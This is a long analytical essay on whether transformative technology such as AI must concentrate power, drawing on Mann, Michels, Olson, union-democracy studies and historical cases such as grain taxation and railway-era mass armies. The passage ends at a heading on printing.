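# Must transformative technology concentrate power, and can influencing the powerful steer it to good use?

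## What the two claims say and how concentration is measured

Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. This definition goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, and Stead and Hobbs adapt it for artificial intelligence (AI) in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Power is concentrated to the degree that a small share of people can decide important outcomes without the consent of the rest. Political thinkers have long asked whether any society can avoid such concentration. Very capable AI has revived the question because it may be a transformative technology, one that changes how most production, fighting or governing happens.

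Two claims often appear together in this debate. The concentration claim is that power always gathers in a few hands, and that transformative technology, above all very capable AI, cannot be an exception. The influence claim is that where checks on power-holders fail, the best course is to influence those power-holders to use the technology well. A check is any person, body or practical need that can stop, remove or punish a power-holder. Influence means changing what a power-holder does through argument, information, position, pressure or appeal, without the authority to overrule them.

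A recent case involves both claims. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI systems, announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), in the week before the announcement the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades, Bitcoin's price plunged, and mixed messages left even security experts unsure how bad things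 were. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it "critical that the frontier model companies act responsibly".

A small number of company staff and officials thus decided what billions of internet users would learn about the security of their own accounts. They may well have been right, since publishing an attack before anyone can defend against it mostly helps attackers. Clayton's remark was an appeal, but he spoke for a government that can also compel. American voters have only a distant check on that government, and users in other countries have none. But two companies reached such results independently, so neither had the discovery to itself.

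The influence claim depends on the concentration claim, so the meaning of "unavoidable" matters a good deal. If nothing can keep power from concentrating, persuading those who hold it may be the only option everyone else has. But if resistance sometimes works, courting the powerful takes time that people could use to build checks on them.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Someone who calls concentration unavoidable may mean that it is logically necessary, so that no society with dispersed power could exist. They may mean that power tends to concentrate unless people resist. Or they may be forecasting that concentration is likely if stated conditions hold.

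Necessity is the easiest of these to refute, because one coherent counterexample is enough. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff writes that before the first civilisations there may have been "inverted power structures", in which ordinary members of a group kept would-be rulers in line through gossip, scorn, shunning and, at the extreme, assassination. People could also join another group and leave an aspiring ruler with nobody to rule. Domhoff (2012), in *Einladung zu einer Netzwerktheorie von Macht*, places power based on cooperation first in human history and power over others much later. He hedges about the prehistoric evidence, but the counterexample doesn't depend much on it, because necessity is a claim about logic and nothing in the description of such a group is contradictory.

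The same account gives the tendency its best support. Once farming on river floodplains tied people to one place, leaving became hard, and Domhoff finds fixed structures of domination in every civilisation that followed. Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", on which large organisations come under the rule of a few, also describes a tendency, despite its name. The pattern is striking, but it doesn't show that concentration is inevitable. Every society before modern medicine lost a large share of its children, and nobody concludes that they had to die. The phrase "unless people resist" is also a problem, because a defender of the tendency can attribute every case of dispersed power to resistance, so that no evidence could count against the claim. To be testable, the claim needs some estimate of how much resistance it takes to prevent concentration and how often that resistance succeeds.

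Conditional forecasts need different evidence again. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions. The warning rests on conditions, chiefly that AI replaces most human labour and that automated research may give one developer a large and lasting lead. The profile adds that extreme concentration "certainly doesn't seem inevitable". Testing such a forecast means asking whether the conditions are coming about, and whether the result would follow if they did. Five thousand years of kings are only weak evidence here, because those kings all needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, and the forecast concerns rulers who might not. The forecast could also be sound even if transformative technology does not generally concentrate power. An argument that depends on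 one developer pulling far ahead has little bearing on a world with five evenly matched developers.

The necessity claim implies the two weaker claims, the tendency and the forecast, but does not follow from them. Refuting it therefore does not refute either of them.

The sociologist Michael Mann rejects laws of history altogether in *The Sources of Social Power*, his four-volume work and the main modern history of power. He argues that the twentieth century had strong structural tendencies but that its outcomes were "contingent, double-edged, and subject to reversal". In his view, a small group of statesmen chose the First World War, and without it there would have been no Bolshevik Revolution and no significant fascism. His example makes it harder to treat concentration as a law, because when a few people can decide so much, their mistakes and moods help to determine what happens next,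 including to their own power.

### Few rulers, very different rule

In a country of 60 million people, a parliament of 600 and a dictator's circle of 600 officers each amount to one person in 100,000. "A minority always governs" is true of both, and of nearly any state one could design. The claim that the minority is always equally small and equally unchecked is far stronger, and the historical evidence is against it.

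Mann accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. "There has always in some sense been a ruling class," he said in Adereth's *An interview with Michael Mann*. He also said there that in most historical societies the population did little to constrain political elites, whereas today's state elites are still fairly free in foreign policy but much less so at home.

Mann's best-known distinction is between despotic and infrastructural power, and rulers can gain one while losing the other. Despotic power is power over society, the freedom to act without asking anyone, while infrastructural power is power through society, the capacity to carry out decisions on the ground. Schroeder's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Mann sorts states by the two. Feudal states had little of either. Premodern empires and absolute monarchies had much despotic power but could not reach far into daily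 life. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both. Modern democratic states have little despotic power but much infrastructural power. Their leaders are less free to act as they please than an absolute king was, but they can tax, count and police people in ways he could not. A technology that helps a government carry out its decisions therefore does not necessarily free that government from control by the people it governs.

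### Mann's four sources of power

Mann holds that power comes from four kinds of organisation:

- **Ideological** power comes from organisations that supply meaning, shared norms and ritual, such as churches and mass movements.
- **Economic** power comes from control over how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the things they need.
- **Military** power is organised physical violence.
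- **Political** power is the state's regulation of a territory, through laws, courts and administration.

Domhoff gives Mann's reasons for treating military power as separate from state power, though many theorists combine the two. The earliest states had little or no military capability, and most later ones did not control every armed force in their territory. Some conquering armies were not under any state's control. Even an army that formally obeys the government remains a separate body, which is why coups can happen.

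None of the four sources of power is the basis of the others, but people who hold one can use it to gain another. Money buys political access, and an army can seize a treasury. It therefore matters whether one group holds all four. When different groups hold them, people who lose out in one can turn to another. For example, a merchant can fund a ruler's rival, and a church can refuse its blessing. If one group holds all four, its opponents have no base from which to organise. Mann reserves the term "ruling class" for an economic class that has monopolised the other sources and so dominates society at large.

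Domhoff's main illustration is medieval Europe, where many small, weak states shared one religion, and merchants and artisans gained an independence that Mann considers unparalleled in other civilisations. In China, Domhoff argues, the state tightly controlled trade and no independent religious organisations developed. That is too sweeping, since Buddhist monasteries under the Tang dynasty held enough land and wealth for the emperor to move against them in 845, though the outcome suggests that the state was stronger. Divided elites can also check one another without giving anyone else a say, and Domhoff concedes that Europe was no less hierarchical or brutal for most of its people.

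In the cryptography case, the companies had the knowledge and the computers, and the government had legal authority and armed force. Mann would expect the knowledge to end up serving whoever holds the other sources of power. He argues that science has enormously increased collective power, meaning what people can do together, but gives scientists very little power over others. He cites nuclear power, which economic, political and military leaders turned to their own purposes.

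### The effective number of actors

Talk of "a few hands" invites the question of how few. Political scientists have a standard way to count the parties in a parliament, and it works for any set of actors who divide something between them. Square each actor's share, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed this "effective number" in 1979, according to *The effective number of relevant parties* (Dumont and Caulier, 2005). Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* explains that "effective" here means "in effect". Economists call the sum of squares the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

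If three actors have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, and 1 divided by 0.38 is about 2.6, so power is as concentrated as it would be among 2.6 actors of equal size. The same calculation gives 5 for five actors with 20 percent each, and 1 for a single actor with everything.

The result can be badly misleading when one actor holds more than half the total. Shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent give about 2.2, but under simple majority rule the largest actor decides every vote. Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, uses this case in the JOP Blog's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* to introduce an older measure of voting power, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. It is the proportion of all possible combinations of yes and no votes in which an actor could have changed the outcome by voting differently. For these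 three actors, the values are 1, 0 and 0.

Vetoes cause a subtler problem, because they can make an actor's power differ from its share of the votes. In the earlier example, the actors hold 50, 30 and 20 percent. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, the largest actor cannot pass it alone, but the other two cannot pass it without the largest, because together they hold only 50 percent. Of the eight possible combinations of votes, the largest actor could change the result in six by switching its vote, and each of the others could in two. Their voting powers are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the actor with 30 percent has no more power than the one with 20.

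Dumont and Caulier's remedy is to replace raw shares in the formula with voting power, rescaled to add up to 1. In the veto case, the rescaled values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the effective number falls from 2.6 to about 2.3. In the majority case it falls to 1, as it should. Abizadeh thinks the underlying measure of voting power still leaves something out. If all three actors vote no, none of them could have changed the result alone, yet together they caused it, much as two assassins who fire at once have both killed the victim.

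No version of the formula counts people who have no share, so three generals who split a country equally score 3, the same as three parties that split its voters equally. The formula also leaves out collusion and the overlap between sources of power that worries Mann. For example, the same family may own the largest bank and command the army.

### How power is spread today

Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men in the world are worth around $1 trillion, according to the 80,000 Hours profile. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that the poorest 800 million earn about $1,000 a year each, or some $800 billion in total. The three fortunes together exceed the annual income of roughly the poorest tenth of humanity. This compares wealth with income, so it only gives a sense of scale. The profile adds that global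 income inequality is falling.

The profile counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections and over two billion in electoral democracies. The totals depend on how one classifies a few large countries. They appear to leave India out of the democracies, and including its 1.4 billion people would change both totals considerably.

Output is more widely spread. According to the profile, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, though the United States slightly exceeds that, with about 26 percent at market exchange rates. No company earns as much as 1 percent. The profile bases this on Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is 0.6 percent of the world output of $110 trillion. Revenue includes the cost of what a company buys from its suppliers, so it is normally higher than what the company adds to output. The conclusion therefore still holds.

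These ceilings set a rough minimum for the effective number, because the sum of squared shares can never exceed the largest share. The effective number is therefore at least 1 divided by the largest share, which gives at least 3.8 countries and more than 100 companies. Particular markets can be far more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put NVIDIA's share of the market for AI chips at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026, which gives an effective number of about 1.4 sellers however its rivals divide the rest.

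## Why organisations come to be run by a few

When we count countries or companies, we treat each as a single actor, although a few people inside it usually decide for the rest. Oligarchy is rule by a small group, whatever the formal constitution provides. In the decades around 1900, the Italians Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto and the German Robert Michels argued that a small group rules every large society and organisation. The vote was spreading and mass parties were forming to organise voters, so they had to explain why the many, who now had rights as well as numbers, still did not seem to rule.

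### Mosca and Pareto on ruling minorities

Mosca argues that a few come to rule because small groups find it easier to act together. In a passage from *The Ruling Class* reproduced by Quotewise, he writes that a hundred men acting together will defeat a thousand who do not agree, because the hundred can deal with the others one by one. He adds that the hundred reach an understanding more easily "simply because they are a hundred and not a thousand". If every member must come to terms with every other, a hundred people need 4,950 conversations and a thousand need 499,500.

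This shows that an organised minority beats an unorganised majority, but not that the majority must stay unorganised. A thousand people acting together ought to beat a hundred. Michels later supplied the missing step by arguing that a majority which organises creates a new ruling minority inside itself.

Mosca also argues, in *On the Ruling Class* (1939), that all ruling classes tend to become hereditary "in fact if not in law". Wealth stays in families, and children who grow up around public business learn how to conduct it. Competitive examinations are open to everyone in theory, but most families cannot afford the long preparation. A ruling class declines when society comes to need abilities that the class lacks, as the Venetian nobles declined once they stopped commanding galleys and trading overseas. New sources of wealth or a rise in the practical value of knowledge can cause such a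 decline. On this account, a new technology can unseat a ruling group as well as entrench one, though Mosca expects another minority to take its place.

Pareto built his theory around that replacement, which he called the circulation of elites. He described history as a "graveyard of aristocracies", a phrase quoted in Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026). Hugo Drochon, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, explains the mechanism in Democracy Paradox's *Hugo Drochon Says Elites Are Inevitable* (2026). Pareto took two types of ruler from Machiavelli. "Lions" centralise power and readily use force, while "foxes" prefer bargains, cunning and decentralised rule. Able outsiders may join the governing elite gradually, or overthrow it if it has closed itself off. This pattern concerns only who rules, and a new elite may face far more checks than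 the one it replaced.

### How Michels gets from organisation to oligarchy

Michels looked for oligarchy in the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), where it should have been hardest to find because the party promised to democratise the state and claimed to run itself democratically. The SPD was the world's first socialist party with a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). Michels was active in it from 1902 to 1907. He published his book on the party, *Political Parties*, in 1911 and later supported Mussolini.

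Michels (1966) begins with sympathy for the organisers. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the English edition of his book, he writes that workers on their own are defenceless against employers, so organisation is "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong". But ten thousand members cannot meet whenever a decision is due, and no speaker could make himself heard if they did, so they have to delegate.

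At first, organisations control their delegates closely. An early league of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, and anyone who negotiated wages for it needed written authority signed by every member. Many early English unions chose delegates by lot or had members take turns. Michels says such methods fell out of use as the work grew harder, because a lottery cannot reliably select someone who can negotiate a contract or read accounts.

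Delegates who do this work for years learn tax policy, committee procedure and how to word a motion so that it passes. They see information that members do not, and they run the party's newspapers. Members with full-time jobs elsewhere cannot check their work or easily replace them. Michels regards this indispensability as a leader's main source of power, and he thinks the threat to resign shows how it works. In 1864 a member named Vahlteich proposed changing the rules of the General Association of German Workers, a forerunner of the SPD. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to step down, and the association expelled Vahlteich.

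Michels's other example of this tactic is less convincing. In 1906, 24 of Italy's 27 socialist deputies resigned after clashing with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. The deputies got their way by winning elections, so they may have been closer to the voters than the party members were.

Members, meanwhile, grow passive. Michels describes a party as a pyramid with its voters at the base. Perhaps a tenth of them, or as few as a thirtieth, belong to the party. Fewer attend meetings, fewer still hold office, and half a dozen or so sit on the executive. He attributes this passivity to the pressures of work, but also to hero-worship, the "incurable incompetence" of the masses and a supposed German instinct for obedience. The psychological claims are his least credible today, since they rest on national stereotypes and the crowd psychology of his time.

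In the last step, the leaders' motives change. A factory worker who has become a party official depends on his post for his income and standing, so he comes to value the party's survival above its aims. He and his colleagues unite against challengers or bring them into the leadership. Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*, stresses that Michels credited party leaders with the best intentions and thought that organisation itself diverted them.

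Michels found signs of all this in the SPD. In many towns the leaders nominated one another in rotation as delegates to party congresses, and few ordinary members noticed or objected. So many delegates were party or union officials that people called the meetings "congresses of the party officials". The party opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train its staff. Of 141 students Michels classified, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found a post in it straight after the course and 40 went back to manual work, often resentfully. When young socialists started their own movement, the older leaders disliked it at first, then set up a central committee to guide it. The young held four of the committee's twelve seats.

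Michels knew the party, and his vivid evidence shows that officials controlled procedure. It is weaker evidence that they used this control to defeat what members wanted, because he does not count how often officials and members disagreed or who won.

### Olson's arithmetic of small and large groups

The American economist Mancur Olson found a reason for passivity that doesn't require members to be incompetent or servile. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he pointed out that when a group wins something all its members will enjoy, anyone who works for it bears the full cost of that work but receives only a share of the gain. If V is the total gain, n the number of members who share it equally and c the cost of securing it, one member will pay for the whole effort alone only if

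V / n > c

Suppose the five top officials of a union with 50,000 members want to raise their own pay by $500,000 a year in total, and a campaign to win or block the raise would cost $50,000. Each official stands to gain $100,000, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. The members together stand to lose the same $500,000, but that is only $10 each. A member who paid for the opposing campaign alone would spend $50,000 to save $10. If the members split the bill, each would spend $1 to save $10. But each does better by keeping the dollar and letting the others pay, and if the others don't pay, one dollar achieves nothing.

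Olson thought large groups could still act if they compelled members to contribute, as unions do in workplaces where everybody must pay dues, or offered something only members get, such as insurance. But somebody has to collect the dues and run the insurance, so the group needs the kind of permanent staff that worried Michels.

The formula also leaves out conviction. According to Tolbert and Hiatt's *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, the March of Dimes, an American charity, mobilised thousands of volunteers over twenty years to raise money for polio research. Its later history looks more like Michels's account. By the time a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, the charity had full-time staff and long-term contracts, and it took up birth defects instead of disbanding. The staff kept their jobs, but birth defects were also a sensible cause for people who had become very good at raising money, so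 either self-interest or conviction could explain the change.

Companies have the same problem. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that when thousands of people each own a small share of a company, they lose control of its managers. Managers have a large say in choosing the directors who are supposed to supervise them, and shareholders usually approve the candidates. Tolbert and Hiatt report that shareholders at more than sixty companies voted in 2006 and 2007 on proposals for an advisory vote on executive pay, and that the proposals won a majority at only two. Most shareholders got this modest check through a law Congress passed in 2010, which made such votes compulsory for listed American companies. It is less clear whether scattered owners also lose money, because some studies found higher profits where ownership was concentrated and others found no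 difference.

### The printers who kept two parties

Michels's law is hard to test as he argued it, because he had an answer to every counterexample. When leaders gave way to members, he said they were only pretending to submit. When miners in the Ruhr struck against their leaders' wishes in 1905, he attributed the strike to a misunderstanding. A fair test needs evidence that could count for or against the law, such as whether officers ever lose their posts.

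The sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman found such signs in the International Typographical Union, the North American printers' union. Two lasting parties competed for control, the main offices changed hands fairly often, and members took a real interest in the union's politics. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* describes their 1956 book, *Union Democracy*, as an extended rebuttal of Michels.

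Tolbert and Hiatt summarise the conditions that the three credited for the union's democracy. Events early in the union's history had made open opposition respectable. Members could force a referendum, so leaders did not fully control the agenda. Members also elected officers directly, rather than through a small congress of delegates, which leaders could have managed more easily. Officers earned little more than working printers, which made losing office bearable. Because printers worked odd hours, they spent much of their free time together and talked about union politics.

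Most of these conditions relate directly to a step in Michels's argument. Low pay for officers gives them less reason to cling to office, and friendships at work make it easier to stay informed. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Lipset looks back on the study and says it showed that people with similar personal traits behave differently in different social environments. That counts against Michels's belief that the masses are passive by nature.

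One union is weak evidence of how often organisations avoid oligarchy, and Lipset and his colleagues treated the printers as a rare exception. No one can tell which condition mattered most, because the union had all of them at once. Being printers was not enough to prevent oligarchy. Drochon reports that the SPD branch in Marburg, where Michels was active, also had many printing workers, and that they tended to defer to university men like him. The conditions also did not last. Computers took over typesetting, and in the 1980s the union merged into a larger one.

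### Organisations that resisted or reversed oligarchy

Some groups avoid oligarchy by refusing to delegate. Tolbert and Hiatt describe a 1979 study by Joyce Rothschild-Whitt of worker-run collectives that took key decisions by consensus. They rotated jobs so that nobody monopolised a skill, kept rewards nearly equal and chose members with similar values. This removes the delegation on which Michels's argument rests, but it probably suits only small groups. Many American movements of the 1960s and early 1970s tried something similar, and some found that they could barely act. The feminist writer Jo Freeman argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that a group without formal leaders still acquires informal ones, whom nobody can vote out.

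Leadership by a few does not necessarily make everyone else passive. Paul Osterman studied a campaigning organisation whose leadership was bureaucratic and, in Tolbert and Hiatt's terms, oligarchic. Its volunteers still stayed heavily involved. He attributed this to training that taught them to take part and to a culture that accepted dissent.

Reversal is rarer, and help from outside seems to matter. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman compared local unions in northern California, some of which had gone from cautious routine back to recruiting and protest. The locals that changed most had gone through a political crisis that brought in new leaders, they had staff with experience in other movements, and the national union pushed for the change. So a higher level of the hierarchy helped remove entrenched local leaders, which counts against the hope that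 members will do it alone.

Better communication has not removed the problem either, and Michels had suggested that it wouldn't. Wikis, websites that any user can edit, are a good test because their members don't need to meet in person. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill examined 683 of them in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014). As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing administrators more often undid the work of experienced contributors. Few of these administrators had salaries to protect, so something besides money must also make leaders hold on to power, perhaps status or attachment to what they had built.

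### Whether Michels chose the wrong case and the wrong standard

Michels's choice of a party devoted to democracy was a reasonable way to look for a general law, because if even the SPD was oligarchic, less idealistic parties probably were too. But by his own account, the party was unusual in ways that favoured oligarchy. He says that its unusually solid structure had carried conservative tendencies to an extreme, and that its founders had exceptional prestige because they had lived through years of persecution under the anti-socialist laws. Nettl, in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model*, notes that the party also considered itself largely outside the political life of imperial Germany. Members of a party with no prospect of governing could hardly judge their leaders by what they did in government.

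A deeper objection is to Michels's standard of democracy, which Drochon calls "Rousseauian". It requires members to rule directly in some sense, so any gap between leaders and followers counts as a loss of democracy. By that definition, delegation is oligarchy, and the evidence about congresses and party schools is irrelevant. A more useful standard is whether members can remove their leaders and get the policies they want. The SPD looks better by that standard. Michels saw the party's drift from revolution to reform as a betrayal because he assumed that workers were revolutionary. Drochon, drawing on later scholars, argues that most members preferred reform, in which case the leaders were doing what members wanted.

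Max Weber, Michels's mentor, had raised a similar doubt in a letter of December 1910. A shoemaker has power over his customer because he knows how to make shoes, Weber wrote, but the customer also has power over the shoemaker because he pays. Party members likewise pay dues and vote. The comparison is a little generous to parties, since a customer can usually find another shoemaker more easily than a socialist could find another mass party, but it shows why it matters whether members have somewhere else to go.

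Drochon points out that the German original of Michels's slogan, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", refers only to a *tendency* to oligarchy. The 1915 English edition also lists two forces within democracy that counter this tendency: education, which makes people better at criticising leaders, and growth in the number and variety of parties. Michels dropped this list from the 1925 edition, by which time he had moved towards fascism.

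The political scientist Robert Dahl later objected that even if every party is an oligarchy, a system of competing parties need not be one. Similarly, most companies are run from the top but still have to please customers who can leave. Drochon goes further, arguing that if a minority always rules, democracy consists in continually challenging it. Real change, in his view, comes when a movement from below joins with a breakaway part of the established elite. He borrows Michels's fable of a dying peasant who tells his sons that treasure is buried in the field. They find none, but their digging improves the soil.

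Drochon's account fits the SPD well, which never carried out its revolution but did win real benefits for its members. But the account is too broad as a definition of democracy. A reviewer in American Affairs reads it as a case for "a proper kind of elite rule", and Drochon himself accepts that a successful challenge may leave people with less say than before. Competition gives ordinary people a say only when the rivals need their support and the winner cannot abolish the next contest.

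### Which steps hold generally

Almost any large organisation has to delegate. One scholar whom Drochon cites puts the limit for an organisation of equals at under 1,000 members, and the printers had officers too. Officers' advantage over members in skill and information is almost as general, because officers do the job full-time. Open accounts, rotation and training can reduce that advantage, but they make the organisation somewhat less efficient.

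Passivity varies much more, depending on what members must give up to take part, how much each has at stake, and whether they know one another. How hard leaders fight to stay depends on what they would lose by leaving, and the printers' modest salaries seem to have made a difference. Whether leaders succeed depends on whether their opponents can reach the members and win a vote.

Michels was largely right that a few will lead any large organisation, but wrong to think that the rest can almost never replace them. The printers replaced their leaders through two parties, which were themselves organisations with their own leaders. The threat to the people in office came mainly from a second small group that wanted their jobs.

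## When new technology concentrated power and when it spread it

A group that wants to replace the people in power needs money, a way to reach supporters and sometimes weapons. New technology changes how hard these are to get, who can supply them, and how many people a ruler depends on. Five properties of a technology seem to matter most: how much it costs to start using, how much large operations outperform small ones (economies of scale), how easily others can copy it, how easily someone can seize what it produces, and how many people it takes to operate.

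### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because workshops almost anywhere could make muskets. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Abyssinians could fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every military development favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three could by 1945.

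Orwell expected the atomic bomb to continue the trend towards concentrated power, because only three or four countries had the industry to build one. He predicted that two or three "monstrous super-states" would divide the world, tacitly agree not to bomb each other and leave everyone else with no hope of revolt. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he wrote, it might have ended civilisation, or it might have ended the centralised police state.

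Orwell's rule fits the colonial wars on his list better than it fits the history of democracy. Most Western countries extended the vote to all men and then to women between about 1870 and 1945, while they were buying machine guns, battleships and bombers. Absolute monarchs and slave traders used muskets, as did revolutionaries. Orwell allowed for exceptions, and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition that could excuse almost any failure of the rule. The rule also considers who can make a weapon but not how many people are needed to use it, and a ruler whose expensive weapons need a million soldiers still depends on those soldiers.

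### Requiring a political order and merely suiting one

A technology may often appear alongside a certain kind of rule without needing it to work. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular arrangement of power, as a car requires wheels, from those that are strongly compatible with one but could work under another. He also asked whether the arrangement applies only inside the technical system or to the society around it.

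The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a particular form of authority. Anything so lethal needs a rigid, centralised chain of command, whatever the country's politics. But that hierarchy is internal to the weapons system. Britain and North Korea both keep strict control of their warheads but otherwise have little in common politically. Winner did worry that the habits of command could spread. He discusses a 1975 study by Russell Ayres of plans to fuel reactors with plutonium. Ayres expected the danger of theft to create pressure to strengthen central authority and weaken courts and legislatures.

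Winner's tomato harvester belongs in the looser category. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a whole row of tomatoes in one pass. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Nobody seems to have planned this concentration, and the machine didn't strictly require large farms, since small growers could in principle have shared one. The figures probably overstate the machine's effect, because the United States also ended its main programme for Mexican farmworkers in 1964, which pushed growers to mechanise.

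In another of Winner's examples, the owner deliberately used new technology to break a union. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago foundry. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then unskilled workers had replaced the union's members, and the union was gone. So when a technology and concentrated power appear together, the powerful may have chosen the technology to strengthen their control.

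### Grain, taxes and the first states

One of the oldest cases is the rise of states after people began to farm. The usual explanation is that farming produced a surplus, which fed rulers, soldiers and clerks. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that the important change was the kind of food. Grain ripens all at once and has to be stored for the year, so a tax collector can find it. People can dig up cassava, a starchy root, at any time of year, but it rots soon after harvest, so it is hard to confiscate and almost impossible to carry to a distant court.

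On this account, a ruler doesn't need to wait for a surplus. If he takes grain from farmers who have none to spare, the population shrinks. With fewer farmers on the same land, each produces more, until they grow more than they need to live and the ruler takes the difference. Stored grain also attracts bandits, so farmers want protection, and they can pay for it with the same grain.

To test this, Mayshar and his co-authors used an atlas of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies, most of them observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It grades political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. They estimated an equation of this form:

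hierarchy = α₁ × (cereals are the main crop) + α₂ × (land productivity) + other factors

Chiefs might have made their subjects grow grain, in which case hierarchy would have led to cereal farming rather than the reverse. The researchers therefore calculated how many more calories per hectare the best cereal would yield in the local climate than the best root or tuber. They used this advantage to predict which societies grew cereals, and compared the predictions with each society's level of hierarchy. Relying on cereals raised hierarchy by more than one level, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. Land productivity made no significant difference. They found the same pattern when they examined how the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492 changed what each region could grow.

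The result from the atlas depends on choices made in the analysis. *The Origin of the State* (Cook, Duprey and colleagues, 2023), a replication with the same title as the original paper, reproduced the main estimates and then tried other reasonable choices. Capping the most extreme 3 percent of values for the cereal advantage reduced the effect by about half and left it no longer statistically significant. Controlling for both climate type and land productivity also removed its significance. Among farming societies, those that relied more on agriculture had more hierarchy whichever crop they grew. The replication did not cover the other datasets, including the one on the exchange of crops.

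*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) supports part of the argument by a different method. It places 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to estimate which traits came first. Grain most likely preceded states and predicted taxation, while intensive agriculture was as likely to follow states as to cause them. Some of the samples are small, and the estimated order depends on the model's assumptions. *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson's summary of the work, adds that crops that were hard to tax tended to disappear as states formed. This suggests that states, once formed, favoured the crops they could tax, much as McCormick chose his machines.

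According to the blog post *The Origins of States*, David Schönholzer and Pieter François reject crop type as the explanation and find that states typically emerged in rich environments that people could not easily leave. This fits Domhoff's point about farmers on floodplains. Both accounts can be partly right, since people are easier to tax when they can neither hide their food nor move away.

Taxable food explains why rulers could exist better than it explains how they ruled. *Scale Raises the Ceiling* (Human Bridges, 2026) attributes the difference between autocracy and democracy to how governments fund themselves, drawing on archaeological work by Gary Feinman, David Stasavage and others.

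### Railways and the mass army

Railways made governments need far more people, although by Orwell's rule they should have favoured despots, since they were expensive and suited central control. Before railways, an army of millions would soon have starved, because its food had to come by wagon or from the surrounding land. France first used railways on a large scale in war in Italy in 1859.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measured the effect with data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, including 443 country-years of war. It compared each country with itself before and after three dates. After 1859, armies were on average about 2 million soldiers larger, and the share of the population in uniform rose by 2.1 percentage points. That share had averaged only 1.6 percent in eighteenth-century wars. After 1970, when cruise missiles made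 it easier to strike from a distance, the share fell by about as much. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no significant difference across the great powers.

Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income and other factors. This link might be misleading if governments that wanted big armies built more railways. Onorato and his co-authors say that governments expecting war tended to nationalise railways but generally did not build more of them. A more serious weakness is that leaving out both world wars changed the results considerably. The evidence for the decline after 1970 is also thinner, because great powers have fought few wars since then.

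Governments filled these armies through conscription, with few exemptions for the rich. According to the study, Russia introduced it in 1874, France in 1905 and Britain in 1916. Several countries widened the vote around the First World War, and democracies mobilised a share of their people about 1.3 percentage points larger than other states did. People who could vote may have been more willing to fight, or governments that needed soldiers may have had to offer them something in return.

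But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also raised huge conscript armies. A ruler who needs millions of soldiers does not have to please them if he can punish each one who refuses. Soldiers gain power over him when they refuse together. In Petrograd in 1917, the garrison joined the crowds it was supposed to disperse, and the tsar abdicated within days.

### Printing and the people who could stop it

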